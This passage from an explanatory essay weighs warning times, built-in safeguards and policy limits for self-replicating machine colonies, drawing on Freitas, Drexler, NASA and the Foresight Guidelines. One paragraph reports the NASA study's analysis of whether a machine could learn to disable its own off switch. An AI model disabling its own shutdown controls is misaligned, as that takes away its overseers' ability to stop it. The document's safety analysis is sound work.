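Finney also objected to the assumed energy use of 100 MJ per kilogram. At 10 MJ per kilogram, Freitas's faster scenario would take about three weeks instead of seven months. Finney pointed out that plants already need only 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. Bradbury answered that early nanotechnology would be less efficient than biology, and that he knew of no evidence that machines could be both very efficient and fast.

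Nearly all of the 38 MJ in the comparison with plants is energy that the plant stores in its sugar, so the comparison is little help in estimating how much heat a builder must waste. Bradbury's point about speed is reasonable for machines that waste almost nothing, but 10 MJ per kilogram is still a hundred times the lowest figure Drexler considered possible. Finney was right that the warning time depends heavily on a number nobody knows.

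Finney's most important objection was that detecting the machines is different from defeating them. He pointed out that Freitas gave the defenders a worldwide fleet of microscopic inspectors, among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, but assumed the replicators were less efficient than grass. Bradbury replied that monitoring could start with existing instruments for measuring heat and gases, and that destroying a complicated machine takes much less energy than building one. He thought people could deploy stockpiled weapons in days to weeks, but that even 20 months might not be enough to save them if they had ignored the threat.

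Given this reply, the warning is useful only to people who have already prepared, and the argument about energy matters more. A deployment that takes weeks fits easily into seven months but might take up all of a three-week warning.

Lorrey (2000), in *Re*, added that crowding would slow growth, since only machines at the edge of a colony would have any material to consume. As with the desert colonies, starting from many places would weaken this limit. The dispute over heat matters less for sun-powered machines on rock.

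### Limits built into the machines

Designers could also make uncontrolled copying difficult from the start by using a broadcast architecture, in which the machines receive their instructions from an outside transmitter and stop copying when it stops. This safeguard fails if someone gives the machines a stored copy of the instructions. By NASA's upper estimate, the description of a lunar factory would take a trillion bits, which would fit on a modern memory card the size of a fingernail. Every new copy would still need its own card, so a broadcast system is safer if the machines cannot make or obtain memory.

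Freitas and Gilbreath suggest cutting the power by remote control, which they expect to be fairly easy in a large factory with a central power supply. A colony with solar panels on every square metre has no single switch, so every section would need its own receiver, and a section with a faulty receiver would keep working. Freitas and Gilbreath also warn that a large population of smaller machines, weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes, might be almost physically impossible to control.

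Withholding an imported part or an element stops copying only until the machines' owner finds another supplier or a substitute. The Foresight Guidelines, voluntary rules for nanotechnology that Freitas, Merkle and others helped to draft in 1999 and 2000, recommend making machines depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. A person could still manufacture the substance, even though a machine could not find it in the ground.

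Another safeguard is a counter that stops copying after a fixed number of generations. Freitas and Merkle point out that this is incomplete unless each machine can also make only a fixed number of copies. With a limit of ten generations and two copies per machine, one seed leads to a total of 2,047 machines. With ten copies per machine the total is 11 billion, and with no limit on copies there is no upper bound. Both limits fail if a counter is faulty and its fault is passed on to its copies.

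Expiry dates also do little to slow growth if they are counted from the day each machine is finished. If each machine lasts five years but copies itself in six months, the population grows almost as fast as if the machines lasted for ever. A fixed calendar date that every copy inherits would work much better.

Encryption is meant to prevent a copying error from producing a new kind of machine that still works. In an unencrypted description, one wrong digit might change only the length of one part. The Guidelines recommend encrypting the description so that any error scrambles it and the machine can build nothing. Some common ciphers scramble only a small block around the error, so the designer has to choose the method carefully. Encryption does not stop accurate copying or correct faults in the equipment that reads the description.

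Such errors matter because, as Freitas and Gilbreath warn, natural selection would favour machines that copy themselves and neglect everything else. Suppose normal machines use half their output for useful products, while one in a million has a fault that makes it produce only copies. If the faulty machines double in number every six months and the normal ones every year, the faulty machines will match the normal ones in number after about 20 years. Regular inspection could easily catch the fault in a factory, but inspecting machines across a continent would be much harder.

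The NASA study also proposes machines that respond to crowding by losing the ability to copy themselves or by going to a central site to be dismantled. This could keep a fenced site from overfilling, but it would not stop a colony from spreading across open land, because the machines at its edge are never crowded.

The study also considered whether a machine could learn to disable its own off switch. It concluded that the machine would need at least four abilities: to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and rebuild its own hardware. The study could not determine whether these would be enough. A replicator that must repair itself without human help needs some of these abilities, so leaving them all out would make it less useful.

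### Manufacturing without free-living machines

The simplest safeguard is to build factories that cannot gather their own raw materials. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper by Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler, argues that useful molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarises the paper's argument that systems that do not replicate themselves do the work more simply and efficiently. A factory supplied with purified chemicals and outside power needs no equipment for finding raw materials, processing many different kinds of them or withstanding outdoor conditions.

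Such a factory can still help to make more factories. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's example of a blacksmith, who can use one set of tools to make another, although the tools do nothing on their own. Production can therefore grow exponentially while people control an essential step. The safeguard disappears if somebody automates that step too. For example, a blacksmith's tools, a robot blacksmith and a machine that supplies ore and fuel would together be a replicator.

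Phoenix and Drexler's argument is strong for products that a factory can make from prepared chemicals. It is weaker for the desert colonies, whose designers wanted them because they would find their own materials and spread over large areas. A colony of auxons that worked as intended would break the Guidelines' rule that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

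Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building foraging replicators, with an exception for computer simulations. According to Freitas and Merkle, a 2003 bill in the US House of Representatives called for a study of possible safety standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines, among other subjects. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible for manufacturing.

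### When the owners want growth

Most of these safeguards are meant for machines that escape human control. Freitas thought that replicators able to consume the living world were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because building them would take a long, deliberate effort. The same is true of machines that feed on rock. A copying error would not turn a machine shop into a mine, smelter and solar-panel factory. People would have to design all that equipment, and they would probably do so because they wanted the colony to grow.

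Deliberate expansion therefore seems the more likely way for such machines to cover a large area. In a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, Freeman Dyson imagined self-reproducing industry whose programs would always remain under human control, but warned that unwise use would be "a rapid road to ecological disaster". Drexler complained in 2004 that talk of runaway machines had distracted from serious issues, including strategic competition.

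Detection does little to stop an owner who expands openly. Everyone could see the colony in satellite pictures, but the owner would have legal rights, paying customers and perhaps a government's protection. Each doubling would bring in more money and make more people dependent on the colony's output. Freitas and Gilbreath similarly argued that people can rarely shut down computers or public institutions once society relies on them.

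The built-in limits also would not restrain the owner, who could keep broadcasting instructions, reset the counters and replace expired machines. A manufacturer could try to keep control by selling sterile "mule" factories, which make goods but lack a program or process needed to copy themselves. The NASA study predicted a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would restore the missing ability, and concluded that companies and governments probably could not hold back the technology for long.

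Relying on an imported part gives outsiders more control over a colony than the other built-in limits do, provided the owner doesn't make the part. If the colony needs new chips for every doubling, the chipmakers or their governments can slow its growth by refusing to sell. They lose that power if a rival sells the chips instead or the colony grows large enough to support its own chip plant.

Otherwise, people would have to limit the colony through land rights, permits, taxes or treaties, which can be slow. Governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982, and it came into force only in 1994. During nine years of negotiation, a colony that doubled in area every six months would grow from the size of a football field to about 1,800 square kilometres. It could in theory cover all the land on Earth within the next twelve years, before such a treaty came into force.
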